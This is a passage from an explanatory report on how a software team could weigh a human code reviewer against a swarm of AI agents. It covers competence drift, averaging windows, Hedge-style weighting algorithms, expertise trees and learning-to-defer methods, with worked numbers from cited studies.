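The ratings also look more certain than they are. The model estimated a probability of more than 99.9% that the top agent, Claude Cowork, was better than Claude Code in second place. But when Shao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their sessions and recalculated the ranking, Claude Cowork came first only 71.3% of the time. These two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the model's margins of error are too narrow. The model has no term for task difficulty or for a person's strengths on particular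 tasks, and the researchers had too little data to analyse subgroups.

### What can change?

So far we have assumed that competence stays fixed. Recorded scores can change because the mix of tasks, the standard for a right answer, the person, or the agents changed, and each cause calls for a different response.

A change in the mix of tasks can reverse the overall ranking even if nobody gets better or worse. If library updates grow from 50% to 80% of the work in the earlier example with two kinds of task, the reviewer's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 71% and the swarm's rises from 75% to 84%. Separate estimates for each kind of task would not change, so the old outcomes are still useful.

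Those estimates can still fail if a new product changes what a library update involves. Byun and Wilder tested whether the relationship between human and AI judgments on one topic carried over to another, and found that it could vary by topic in ways that were hard to predict. In forecasting, changes in prediction error sometimes coincided with large changes in the correlation between human and AI forecasts.

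The standard for a right answer can change too. If a company introduces a stricter security rule, an edit to login code that was safe last month may be unsafe today. The team can rescore old answers under the new rule, but it cannot know what the reviewer or the agents would have answered if they had known the rule. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites research that treats changes in the relationship between inputs and correct labels as the central obstacle to machine learning in official statistics. The labelling system it describes gives each human assessor a single running reliability score, because the operation needed a number it could audit. A fall in that score does not show whether the assessor has become less careful or the categories have changed.

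### How much does a person's competence change?

People's accuracy can vary within a day. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) compared mammogram readings by 197 radiologists at different hours. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. It was higher again in the early afternoon and lower in the late afternoon. The researchers found no significant effect of time of day on cancer detection.

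This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. The radiologists were reading test cases in a workshop, and the study compared readings from different hours instead of following each radiologist through a morning. Some of the difference may be due to different radiologists reading at different hours, although the analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship training.

A much larger study of routine screening, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), found smaller changes across 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Between the 10th and the 150th mammogram in an uninterrupted batch, the estimated share of cancers that a radiologist caught fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Because cancer is rare in screening, the overall share of correct readings rose by about one percentage point, so a team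 that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the radiologists were improving even as they missed more cancers.

The effect also differs between people. In a study of breast screening with 3D mammography, summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022), less experienced radiologists recommended more follow-up imaging later in the day. The study found no evidence of an increase among those with more than five years of experience.

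In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared the accuracy of 2,571 online workers between the first and second halves of a session in which each labelled 200 simple images. Accuracy fell by more than ten points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the falls.

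Only 0.7% of the workers declined this much, and they did so in different ways. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and then recovered. A third improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A method that assumes a steady decline would misestimate all three workers' accuracy.

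Over longer periods, using AI may reduce a person's skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI assistance did better while they had it, but afterwards performed worse without it and gave up more often. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where participants who asked for AI help did worse after it was removed. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

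*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), however, reviews an experiment that detected neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning. It also describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help reduced later performance, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. These experiments mostly involve learners or short tasks, so they provide limited evidence about an experienced code reviewer.

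The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this a contested first signal, because the study was observational and an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from the same class of AI assistance. If the effect is real, a reviewer's competence depends partly on how the team uses the swarm. Giving the swarm more weight could make the reviewer less competent, and that decline would appear to justify the change.

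### How often do the agents change?

A person's competence usually changes gradually, but an agent's can jump when its developer releases a new model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the leading model on its capabilities index has held first place for a median of about seven weeks, as of 2026. A team that always switched to the leader would collect about 160 checked outcomes in that time, or eight for each kind of change, and could reliably detect only an overall gap of 11 points or more. Many teams switch less often, but a product can change under the same name, as Bugbot does with its frequent releases.

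Old scores are still some evidence about a new model, but nobody can be sure how much. The team can instead test the new agents on old changes whose outcomes it knows. This would be impractical with a reviewer, who remembers the cases and has other work to do. The tests can overestimate the agents' competence if the model saw the code and its later corrections during training. They also leave the reviewer's competence uncertain. Even if the team knew that the swarm was right exactly 75% of the time, it would need more than 500 checked outcomes to establish that a reviewer with 80% accuracy was better.

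*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* runs the old and new models on the same tasks before making a replacement permanent. Under its lenient standard, 600 labelled tasks are enough to detect a gap of 1.7 to 3.4 points, depending on how often one model is right and the other wrong. The experiments did not record how often that happened, so their precision is unknown. The software team would need six months to collect 600 checked outcomes.

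### How far back should the team look?

When competence changes, the team has to decide how many past outcomes to use. A long record averages out luck but includes results from a time when the reviewer was better or worse. The best number is easy to calculate if competence changes at a steady rate.

Suppose that the reviewer's competence changes by d with each checked outcome, and that the team averages the last w outcomes. The variance due to chance is v/w, where v = p(1 − p). The outcomes in the average are about w/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the reviewer's current competence by about dw/2. Adding the variance to the square of this lag gives the mean squared error:

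error² = v/w + d²w²/4.

The first term falls as w grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives −v/w² + d²w/2 = 0, so the error is smallest at

w = (2v/d²)^(1/3).

At this point the mean squared error is 1.5v/w. Suppose the reviewer is right about 80% of the time, so v = 0.16, and competence changes by ten points per 1,000 tasks, about a month's work. The result depends on how many of those tasks have a checked outcome.

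| Outcomes used in the estimate | Change per outcome | Best number of outcomes to average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 0.01 points | 317 | 2.7 points |
| One task in ten | 0.1 points | 68 | 5.9 points |
| One kind of change, with one task in ten checked | 2 points | 9 | 16 points |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. It is larger than the five-point gap between the reviewer and the swarm even in the middle row, where the team pools all kinds of change. If the team estimates each kind separately, the error is more than three times the gap.

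The typical error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks checked, so the team would have to check eight times as many tasks to halve it. If competence didn't change, four times as many would be enough.

The calculation also makes two assumptions that favor the team. The first is that the team checks a representative sample of tasks, although the answer it acts on can determine which outcomes it sees. The second is that results arrive immediately. If each outcome takes a month to arrive, the estimate lags by a further ten points, which is twice the gap.

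The team also doesn't know the rate of change needed for the formula. If it fits a straight line to a month's 100 checked outcomes, the standard error of the estimated change over that month is about 14 points, so a real ten-point decline would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the team guesses too slow a rate, it will average over too long a period and miss recent changes, while too fast a guess will make it discard useful evidence.

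If the team gradually reduces the weight of older outcomes at the best rate, instead of dropping them all at once, the minimum error under steady change is the same. Extrapolating from a fitted line removes the lag, but doubles the error due to chance for the same number of outcomes. To match the typical error of 5.9 points, the team would need about 180 checked outcomes, and the trend would have to stay straight for almost two months. The image labellers' accuracy did not follow a straight line even within one session.

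None of these methods handles fatigue during the day well. The reviewer judges about 50 changes a day, and the team eventually checks five of them, too few to detect a bad afternoon from that day's results. If the pattern repeats, the team could compare afternoons with mornings over several months. But dividing the day into four periods and the work into 20 kinds creates 80 categories, each with little more than one checked outcome per month.

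A jump in the agents' competence causes a different error. Suppose a new version raises the swarm's accuracy from 75% to 85%. If the team averages the last 68 outcomes, its estimate will still be about five points too low after ten days, and the average will include some of the old version's results for three weeks. With releases as frequent as Bugbot's, the team would almost always be averaging over more than one version.

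The error in the estimated gap between the two parties' scores matters more than the error in either score when a team chooses who decides. Suppose that exactly one party is right on 25% of changes and that the gap moves by ten points per 1,000 tasks. The typical error in the estimated gap is then about seven points if the team pools all kinds of change, and 19 if it estimates each kind separately. If these errors are roughly normal, a team facing a true gap of five points would pick the wrong party 23% of the time with pooling and 39% of the time without it. Separate estimates work better where the gap is large. If the gap moves at the same rate, the team would pick the wrong party about 4% of the time for migrations, where the gap is 35 points, and 11% for library updates, where it is 25.

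## Can the weights be learned by rewarding advisers after each outcome?

Instead of estimating competence, the software team could give every adviser a weight and reduce it each time the adviser is wrong. Simple rules of this kind have a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the advisers share mistakes or change during the month. The guarantee is useful when the team checks every outcome, but not when it checks only one in ten and keeps separate weights for 20 kinds of change.

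### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth introduced the weighted majority algorithm in 1989. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Give each of the 21 advisers (the reviewer and the 20 agents) a weight of 1.
2. For each change, add up the weights behind "safe" and behind "unsafe", and act on the answer with the larger total.
3. When the right answer becomes known, halve the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

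These steps limit how many mistakes the team can make. Whenever the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving that part reduces the total by at least a quarter. After M wrong decisions, the total is at most 21 × (3/4)^M. An adviser who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total. Therefore

(1/2)^m ≤ 21 × (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ 21).

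If the reviewer makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 changes, the team makes at most about 490. That is a poor guarantee, since tossing a coin for each change would result in about 500. A milder penalty lowers the limit only to about 450.

No rule that avoids randomness can guarantee that the team makes fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best adviser. Suppose two advisers always disagree. An opponent who knew the team's rule could decide which answer was correct each time so that the team was always wrong, although one of the two advisers would be right at least half the time.

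### Hedge

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, solves this problem by having the team pick one adviser at random for each change, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and act on that adviser's answer. If 51% of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the team has a 51% chance of making a mistake, whereas a weighted vote would certainly be wrong. Once the outcome is known, the team multiplies the weight of every adviser who was wrong by e^(−η), where the learning rate η sets the size of the penalty.

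The argument for the guarantee is similar to the one above. If a share q of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the update multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηq + η²/8). Adding up q over all T tasks gives L, the team's expected number of mistakes. The best of the N advisers makes m mistakes and keeps a weight of e^(−ηm), which again cannot exceed the total:

e^(−ηm) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), so L ≤ m + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

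A small η makes the second term large, because the team is slow to abandon bad advisers. A large η makes the third term large, because the team overreacts to bad luck. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

L − m ≤ √(T ln N/2).

Researchers call the difference L − m the regret. For 21 advisers and 1,000 tasks, η is 0.156, so each mistake reduces an adviser's weight by 14%, and the regret is at most 39 mistakes. If the reviewer is the best adviser and makes 200 mistakes, the team should expect to make at most 239. That is an accuracy of 76%, barely better than a single agent's 75%. The team would usually do better than this, because the bound covers the worst possible sequence of tasks.

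Separate weights for each kind of change weaken the guarantee. With 50 changes of each kind, the regret is at most √(50 × ln 21/2) = 8.7 mistakes per kind, or about 174 across all 20 kinds. In return, regret is measured against the best adviser for each kind instead of the best adviser overall.

### What Hedge does not learn

Hedge identifies an adviser worth following but does not measure competence. Suppose the reviewer makes 50 fewer mistakes than each agent over the month. The reviewer's Hedge weight is then e^(0.156 × 50) ≈ 2,400 times each agent's, while the reviewer's log-odds weight is only 1.3 times each agent's. Hedge's ratio depends on the difference in their number of mistakes, so it keeps growing as long as the reviewer errs less often. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time would end up with the same advantage over agents who are right 55% of the time. The team therefore cannot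 use the Hedge weights to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

Learning can make the team less accurate. If the 20 agents make mistakes independently, a weighted vote with equal starting weights begins close to the 99% accuracy of a simple majority. After a month, the reviewer's weight would be about 120 times that of all the agents combined, and the team would be right only about 80% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because the reviewer is the best single adviser.

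One solution is to add the swarm's majority vote as a 22nd adviser. This raises the bound only from 39.0 to 39.3 mistakes, and guarantees that the team does almost as well as the majority. The team could also replace the 20 agents with their combined answer. With only two advisers, the bound is 19 mistakes for the month, or 83 if each kind of change has its own weights.

### How much weight should the reviewer start with?

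If the reviewer and the 20 agents all start with the same weight, the reviewer has 1/21 of the total, or 4.8%. If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the reviewer has to make 19 fewer mistakes than each copy to gain half of the total weight. At five fewer mistakes per 100 changes, this takes about 385 changes. With 200 copies and the same learning rate, it would take about 680, even though the extra copies add no information.

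The team could instead give the reviewer half of the total weight at the start and divide the other half among the agents. In the bound, ln N becomes ln(1/w) for an adviser who starts with a share w of the weight. With the same learning rate, the bound on regret relative to the reviewer falls from 39 to 24 mistakes, while the bound relative to any one agent rises from 39 to 43. Giving the reviewer more weight at the start therefore does little harm even if an agent turns out to be better.

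Giving the reviewer half of the starting weight treats the whole swarm as a single adviser. A team with an estimate of the swarm's effective number of votes could choose a share in between. For example, if the swarm is worth 1.6 votes, the reviewer would start with 38%. The starting weights matter most when few outcomes have been checked, because the results then do little to change them.

### What do the extensions cost?

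Basic Hedge assumes that every adviser answers every task and that the team learns every outcome before the next decision. It also compares the team with one adviser for the whole month. Other versions relax each of these conditions but have weaker guarantees. The table shows the bounds for 21 advisers and 1,000 tasks.

| Version | Benchmark | Most extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, every outcome known immediately | Best single adviser | 39 |
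| Fixed share | Best sequence of advisers with one switch | 84 |
| Fixed share | Best sequence of advisers with three switches | 128 |
| Hedge, a random tenth of outcomes checked | Best single adviser | 123 |
| Hedge, every outcome 24 tasks late | Best single adviser | 195 |
| EXP4, four options, only the chosen one tested | Best single adviser | 156 |
| Separate Hedge weights for 20 kinds | Best adviser for each kind | 174 |
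| Separate weights for 20 kinds, a random tenth checked | Best adviser for each kind | 552 |

The last row is the closest to the software team's situation, and its bound is higher than the 500 mistakes the team would expect from tossing a coin for every change.

**Fixed share** is for cases where the best adviser changes. Ordinary Hedge reacts slowly because an adviser with a bad record has to make up for all of it. Suppose a new model raises the agents' accuracy from 75% to 85% halfway through the month. By then, each agent is 25 mistakes behind the reviewer and needs the remaining 500 changes to catch up. In fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, the team takes a small fraction of everyone's weight after each update and divides it equally among all the advisers. This keeps any adviser's weight from falling so low that it takes very long to recover.

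In this example, following the reviewer all month leads to 200 mistakes, and switching to an agent at the right moment leads to 175. Switching could therefore save 25 mistakes, but allowing for one switch raises the bound by 45. The best fraction to redistribute also depends on how often the best adviser changes, which the team doesn't know in advance.

**Sleeping experts** are advisers who answer only some of the tasks. When the reviewer skips a change, the team picks among the agents and leaves the reviewer's weight unchanged. When the reviewer answers, the team updates the weights of those who took part without changing their combined total. The guarantee then compares the team with the reviewer only on the changes the reviewer judged. If the reviewer judged 200 changes, the regret on them is at most 17 mistakes, provided the team sets the learning rate for that number. The comparison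 is fair even if the reviewer receives only hard changes, because the team faces the same ones. But it provides no evidence about how well the reviewer would do on the other 800 changes.

**Late outcomes** force the team to make more decisions before it can learn from earlier ones. A simple solution is to keep several sets of weights and use them in turn. If every outcome arrives 24 tasks late, about half a day's work for the reviewer, the team needs 25 sets, and each set learns from only 40 tasks a month.

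### When the team's decision determines what it learns

The figure of 123 mistakes for a random tenth of outcomes assumes that a change's chance of being checked does not depend on what anyone said about it. But an agent that called every change unsafe would have a perfect record on the outcomes that come to light through failures, so its weight would rise even though its advice was useless. To keep the guarantee, the team would have to choose changes for checking at random, including some that it blocked.

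Computer scientists study a related problem called "bandits with expert advice", after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler learns what the chosen machine pays, but not what the others would have paid. The software team is in the same position when its advisers each recommend one of four fixes for a bug and the team tries only one.

Auer and colleagues' EXP4 adapts Hedge to this setting. After trying a fix, the team divides its result by the probability with which it chose that fix. If the team had a 10% chance of choosing a fix and it failed, the failure counts ten times as much against everyone who recommended it. On average, this makes up for the occasions when the team chose another fix and learned nothing about this one. With K options, the bound is √(2KT ln N). The correction also makes the estimates noisy, because a single result from a fix the team was unlikely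 to choose can change the weights drastically.

When the choice is between "safe" and "unsafe", however, learning that one answer was wrong reveals that the other was right. The team may still never learn how a blocked change would have turned out. Systems that learn online when to defer to a person have the same problem if they receive the outcome of only one party's answer.

Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* that EXP4 tends to settle on one adviser, so it cannot benefit when the group together could do better than its best member. Their alternative, Meta-CMAB, uses regression to predict how good each option is from all the advisers' ratings of it. An adviser who is usually wrong can get a negative weight, and the group can outperform everyone in it. The most successful version tries options on which the advisers agree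 or disagree in unusual ways, because it learns the most from those results.

In simulations, Meta-CMAB overtook the best adviser after about 100 decisions on average. The researchers also tested it with groups of four people on three sets of judgments: the strongest emotion in a picture (about 20 rounds), the relevance of web pages (about 30), and whether smiles were genuine (about 250). Meta-CMAB beat the best person on two of the three, but a simple average did better on the emotion task, where the people were similarly accurate. For web pages and smiles, the correct answer was often missing. The researchers then used a fifth person's answer instead, so the method was partly learning to predict what another person would say.

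### How can a system learn where separate weights are worthwhile?

Keeping separate weights for every kind of change can raise the bound by more than the number of mistakes it prevents. In the earlier case, the reviewer is slightly ahead of the swarm on 18 of the 20 kinds, far ahead on database migrations and 25 points behind on library updates. The best single choice is to follow the reviewer everywhere. Using the swarm for library updates would prevent 12.5 mistakes a month. But separate weights for all 20 kinds raise the bound for two advisers from 19 to 83, an increase of about 65. Separate weights for library updates alone raise it by less than four.

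*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method, called an expertise tree, that looks for such splits automatically. The tree starts with one set of weights for all tasks. It then tests ways of dividing the tasks by features such as file type, with a separate learning rule running on each side. It keeps a split only if the estimated results for the two parts together are better than for the undivided set.

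The researchers calculate when a split is worthwhile. Let p be the share of tasks on one side, R(T) the regret over T tasks without the split, and Δ the average gain per task from using the best policy on each side. If regret grows with the square root of T, the split pays when

Δ × T > (√p + √(1 − p) − 1) × R(T).

A needless split multiplies the regret by at most √2, which happens when it divides the tasks evenly. For library updates, p is 5%, so the right-hand side is about 20% of the regret. That is less than four mistakes if every outcome is checked. If a random tenth are checked, it is 11.7 mistakes, nearly as many as the 12.5 that the split would prevent. At that rate of checking, a month's evidence would not justify the split if the swarm's advantage on library updates were 20 points instead of 25. These figures use Hedge's worst-case bound for the regret and assume that the team already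 knows where to split.

The tasks must also be split correctly, which is difficult. Abels and colleagues simulated groups of 4 or 32 advisers who made 1,000 decisions, and divided the tasks into as many as 64 regions of skill. The weights were updated after each decision, using only the result of the chosen option. Where skill varied by region, a single set of weights failed, while expertise trees learned to use the right advisers. The trees did worse as the number of regions grew. They also did worse when the researchers added features unrelated to skill, because chance patterns led to useless splits. A faster version that never revised its splits was affected most. Even a method given the correct regions did worse when there were more of them, because each region had less data.

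Splitting probably helps a software team less than it helped in the simulations, where each adviser gave honest advice in some regions and deliberately misleading advice in others. Differences between a real reviewer and a swarm are smaller, so they take longer to learn.

### Do these methods work with people?

An experiment with news headlines provides better evidence. For *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of five sets of 48 headlines. Half of the headlines were real, and in the rest the researchers had swapped the groups mentioned, such as men and women. Participants rated how likely each headline was to be real. The researchers then drew groups of 2 to 36 people who had judged the same set and ran each learning method on their answers, with feedback after every decision.

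In groups of 36, the expertise tree began to outperform the best member after 24 headlines, and Meta-CMAB after 42. EXP4 did no better than a simple average, which isn't surprising. Even with two options per decision, its bound for 36 advisers and 48 decisions is 26 extra mistakes, more than random choice would make in total. Over the whole sequence, the tree beat the best member in 45% of the simulated groups of 36, and Meta-CMAB in 30%.

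This is the clearest evidence that a system can learn useful weights for people online from a few dozen outcomes. But the conditions were favourable. Everyone judged every headline, so 24 headlines supplied 864 scored answers. There were only three categories (gender, ethnicity and age), with about eight headlines each. The software team has 20 kinds of change and would need about seven weeks to collect eight checked outcomes for each. Feedback was also immediate and complete, and participants typically finished in nine minutes, which left little time for their competence to change.

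In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) added 18 language models to the same task. They formed groups of eight people, eight models or a mixture, and compared three ways of weighting the members. The table shows the accuracy of the groups of people and of the groups that used the models with the highest scores on a general knowledge benchmark.

| Group of eight | Equal weights | One weight per member | Separate weights for each headline category |
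|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

Mixed groups were the most accurate under all three methods. Using expertise trees to set separate weights for each category added 7.8 points for groups of people, 4.1 for mixed groups and 1.4 for groups of models. Groups of models probably gained least because their members resembled one another, and changing weights between categories helps little when all the members have similar strengths. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 and pairs of people 0.39 on a measure of how often two judges are right and wrong on the same headlines, where 0 means no relationship and 1 the strongest possible one.

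However, Abels and Lenaerts fitted the mixed groups' weights to headlines with known answers and tested them on other headlines, rather than learning the weights online. The result therefore shows how useful such weights can be, but not how quickly a system could learn them during operation. Each person had judged only 48 headlines, or 16 per category, so a mixed group needed few outcomes. But the software team would take more than three months to collect 16 outcomes for each kind of change.

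The task also differs from code review in ways that probably favour mixed groups. The researchers chose headlines likely to provoke biased answers. The participants were ordinary internet users who averaged 55% accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are about two years old. Most importantly, the groups could draw on several people with different strengths, while the software team has only one reviewer.

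## What have systems that learn when to defer to a person achieved?

Learning to defer means training a system to choose, for each task, between its own answer and an expert's. Unlike Hedge, which sets its weights from past mistakes alone, a deferral rule also considers the task at hand. Several such systems have beaten simpler rules in tests. But most of these tests used simulated experts instead of people, and the systems learned from far more outcomes than the software team would ever collect.

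### The ideal rule

Suppose x is a task, y is its right answer and m is the expert's answer. The system makes the fewest mistakes if it defers whenever

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x), taking the maximum over all possible answers k.

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this task. The right side is the chance that the most probable answer is right, given all the information the system can get from the task. An expert who knows something that x leaves out can beat even a system that has learned all it can. If consulting the expert takes time or money, the expert's advantage must also be large enough to justify it.

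The rule applies to single tasks, so it can treat tasks of the same kind differently. On library updates, the swarm is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 65%, so a rule based only on the kind of task would always follow the swarm. But suppose the agents are almost evenly split on a tenth of these updates, and their combined answer on those is right only half the time. If the reviewer is still right on 65% of them, deferring those five of the month's 50 updates to the reviewer gives the team 0.75 more right answers a month, or nine a year.

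In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag published a way to learn both sides of the rule together. The system has one output for each possible answer and one for "defer". Training raises the output for the right answer, and also raises the "defer" output whenever the expert was right. If a is the expert's chance of being right, then with enough data each answer's output approaches P(y = k | x)/(1 + a), and the "defer" output approaches a/(1 + a). All the outputs have the same denominator, so choosing the largest applies the ideal rule. For a change that is 75% likely to be safe and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the outputs would be 0.42 for "safe", 0.14 for "unsafe" and 0.44 for "defer".

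This training requires both the right answer and the expert's answer for every example. A system that starts without this data has to learn from its own decisions, and those decisions affect what it can learn.

### How does selective feedback trap an estimate?

Suppose the team knows that the swarm is right 75% of the time on every kind of change, but does not know that the reviewer is right 80% of the time. It asks the reviewer about five changes of each kind, checks all the answers, and then, for each kind, follows whoever has the better record. The reviewer gets three or fewer of the five right 26% of the time, so the team would wrongly stop consulting the reviewer on about five of the 20 kinds. Without more of the reviewer's answers on those kinds, the team would never discover the error, and it would get about 13 fewer right answers a month for as long as it kept the rule.

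The opposite error, overrating a reviewer, corrects itself. If a reviewer who is right only 70% of the time gets the first five answers right, the team keeps asking them, and their score falls towards 70%.

When a system can learn the right answer only by asking the expert, it can end up trusting itself too much. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can pass queries to experts. They tested a simple version of their method that estimated the model's accuracy as the average of past results. In 100 runs with a small model on mathematics problems, this version deferred between 15% and 31% of queries. Its regret over 100,000 queries ranged from 11 to 10,658, on a scale where one wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

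The runs that deferred least had the highest regret. In those runs, lucky early results made the model look reliable, so the system stopped asking the experts whose answers would have exposed the error. The correlation between deferral and regret was between −0.85 and −0.95 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

### How can a system escape the trap?

One remedy is deliberate exploration, in which the system sends a small random share of tasks to the party it currently rates lower. If the team sends the reviewer five of the 50 library updates each month and acts on the answers, it gets about 1.25 fewer right answers a month. It could avoid that loss by collecting the reviewer's answers without acting on them, but this would still take up the reviewer's time. The bigger obstacle is that few outcomes are checked. If the team checks one change in ten at random, five updates a month provide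 one checked outcome every two months on average.

A system can also base its decisions on a confidence bound instead of an average, so that uncertainty leads it to the decision that provides more information. A team that learns about the reviewer by asking would use the top of the plausible range for the reviewer's accuracy, and would keep asking until the evidence showed that the reviewer was probably worse. Saketos and colleagues use the bottom of the range for the language model's accuracy, because their system learns only when it defers.

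Random audits let a team compare the person with the swarm regardless of whose answer it followed. The team picks changes at random, gets both answers for each one, and establishes the right answer. It can pick some changes more often than others if it records each change's probability of being picked and later divides that change's result by it, as EXP4 does.

For example, if the reviewer and the swarm make independent errors, they disagree on 350 of 1,000 changes. The team could audit 20% of the disagreements and 5% of the agreements, or about 100 changes. On average, the reviewer would be right on 40 of the 70 audited disagreements and 30 of the 32.5 audited agreements, which gives a raw score of 68%. Counting each audited disagreement five times and each audited agreement 20 times gives the true figure of 80%.

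This takes about as much work as checking a random tenth of all changes, but it covers twice as many disagreements, which are the only cases that show which party is better. As with EXP4, very small probabilities would make the estimate noisy. The audit also needs a way to find the right answer without relying on either party's judgment.

### What if the available experts change?

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses random exploration in a system whose experts come and go. For each task, the system receives the task's features and a list of available experts, then either gives one of its own answers or asks one expert. Its only feedback is whether the chosen answer was right and, if it asked an expert, the consultation cost.

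The system gives every possible answer and every expert a score, which is a weighted sum of the task's features. It usually picks the available option with the highest score, but sometimes it picks one at random. After each outcome, it divides the result by the probability that it would make that choice and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The probability of a random pick starts at one half and falls in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of tasks so far. The system would make about 15% of its first 1,000 choices at random, and about 3% of its first 100,000.

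Dang and colleagues prove that the regret over T tasks is at most of order

(B × N^(3/2) × ρ + 1) × T^(2/3).

N is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts, B limits the size of the weights, and ρ limits the size of the features. The benchmark is the best fixed set of weights. Regret per task falls with the cube root of T, so the system needs eight times as many tasks to halve it. The formula omits a constant factor, but even if that constant, B and ρ were all 1, the bound for two answers, one reviewer and 1,000 changes would be about 620 extra mistakes, more than the 500 total mistakes the team could expect from tossing a coin.

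The proof also has two conditions that matter when the experts are people. First, a single set of weights must be, roughly, the best choice on every task. The experts' accuracy can still change, but the system can follow the change only if a feature, such as the time of day, reflects it. Second, the system's choices must not affect the experts' accuracy. This condition would be violated if the system deferred so often that a reviewer tired and became less accurate.

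Regret falls to order √T under a stricter condition, that one option stands out on every task. Dang and colleagues score each possible answer by its probability of being right, and each available expert by one minus the expert's expected cost, which includes both mistakes and fees. The best option must have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, or about 97% for 1,000 tasks.

This condition excludes every task on which deferring would help. The scores of the system's own answers add up to 1, and an expert's score cannot exceed 1, so no expert can have more than half of the total. The condition can hold only if the system is almost certain of the answer and any experts are nearly worthless. Dang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical low-noise case and do not claim that it held in their experiments. A team that needs its reviewer can therefore rely only on the slower rate.

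In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories. It could ask three simulated experts, each of whom knew two categories and guessed on the others. The experts' availability and specialities changed during the run. Those it consulted were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose while the specialities were changing. In another test, using image labels from real people, the system beat a rule based on the model's confidence.

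However, the version used in the news experiment explored much more than the version in the proofs. With the experiment's settings, a system makes 43% of its first 1,000 choices at random. That share falls to about 6% over 100,000 articles, but the software team would make nearly half of its first month's decisions at random.

### What if reviews take time?

KL-PBD, the method that Saketos and colleagues propose, does not need random choices. A language model generates 20 answers to each query, and the system takes the most common one. The share of answers that match it serves as a confidence level, and the system has to learn how often the most common answer is right at each level. The software team could use the votes of its 20 agents in the same way.

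When the system defers, the query joins a queue, and the system learns the right answer only when an expert gets to it. It defers if

c × (1 − h) > M(b),

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and h is the model's accuracy at that confidence level. M(b) is the cost of deferring when b queries are already waiting, including the delay it causes for later queries. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs 0.25. If experts could answer every query immediately, the system would defer whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. As the queue grows, this threshold falls.

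The system does not know h, so it uses a lower confidence bound. If a share a of n reviewed answers were right, the bound is the smallest value q for which

n × [a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T.

The expression in square brackets measures how poorly an accuracy of q fits the results. The table shows the bound for T = 12,000, a year's work for the software team.

| Reviewed answers | Share that were right | Lower bound |
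|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 60% |
| 500 | 90% | 82% |

When 90% of answers are right, the bound passes 75% after about 160 reviewed answers. The team gets only 60 checked outcomes a year for each kind of change. If the system learned about each kind separately, it would still be sending the reviewer every library update after a year, even though the swarm is better at them.

With K confidence levels, the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. If the model's accuracy at every level differs from the threshold by at least γ, the regret grows only as K × ln T/γ. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can achieve substantially better rates in general. But these guarantees are uninformative over short periods, because with the experiments' costs and 21 confidence levels, one term of the full bound is already about 3,400 for 1,000 queries.

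The measured results were much better than the bound. In tests of two Qwen3 models on three sets of questions, with 100,000 queries for each combination, KL-PBD's regret was between 100 and 452, compared with 425 to 2,443 for the version that used plain averages.

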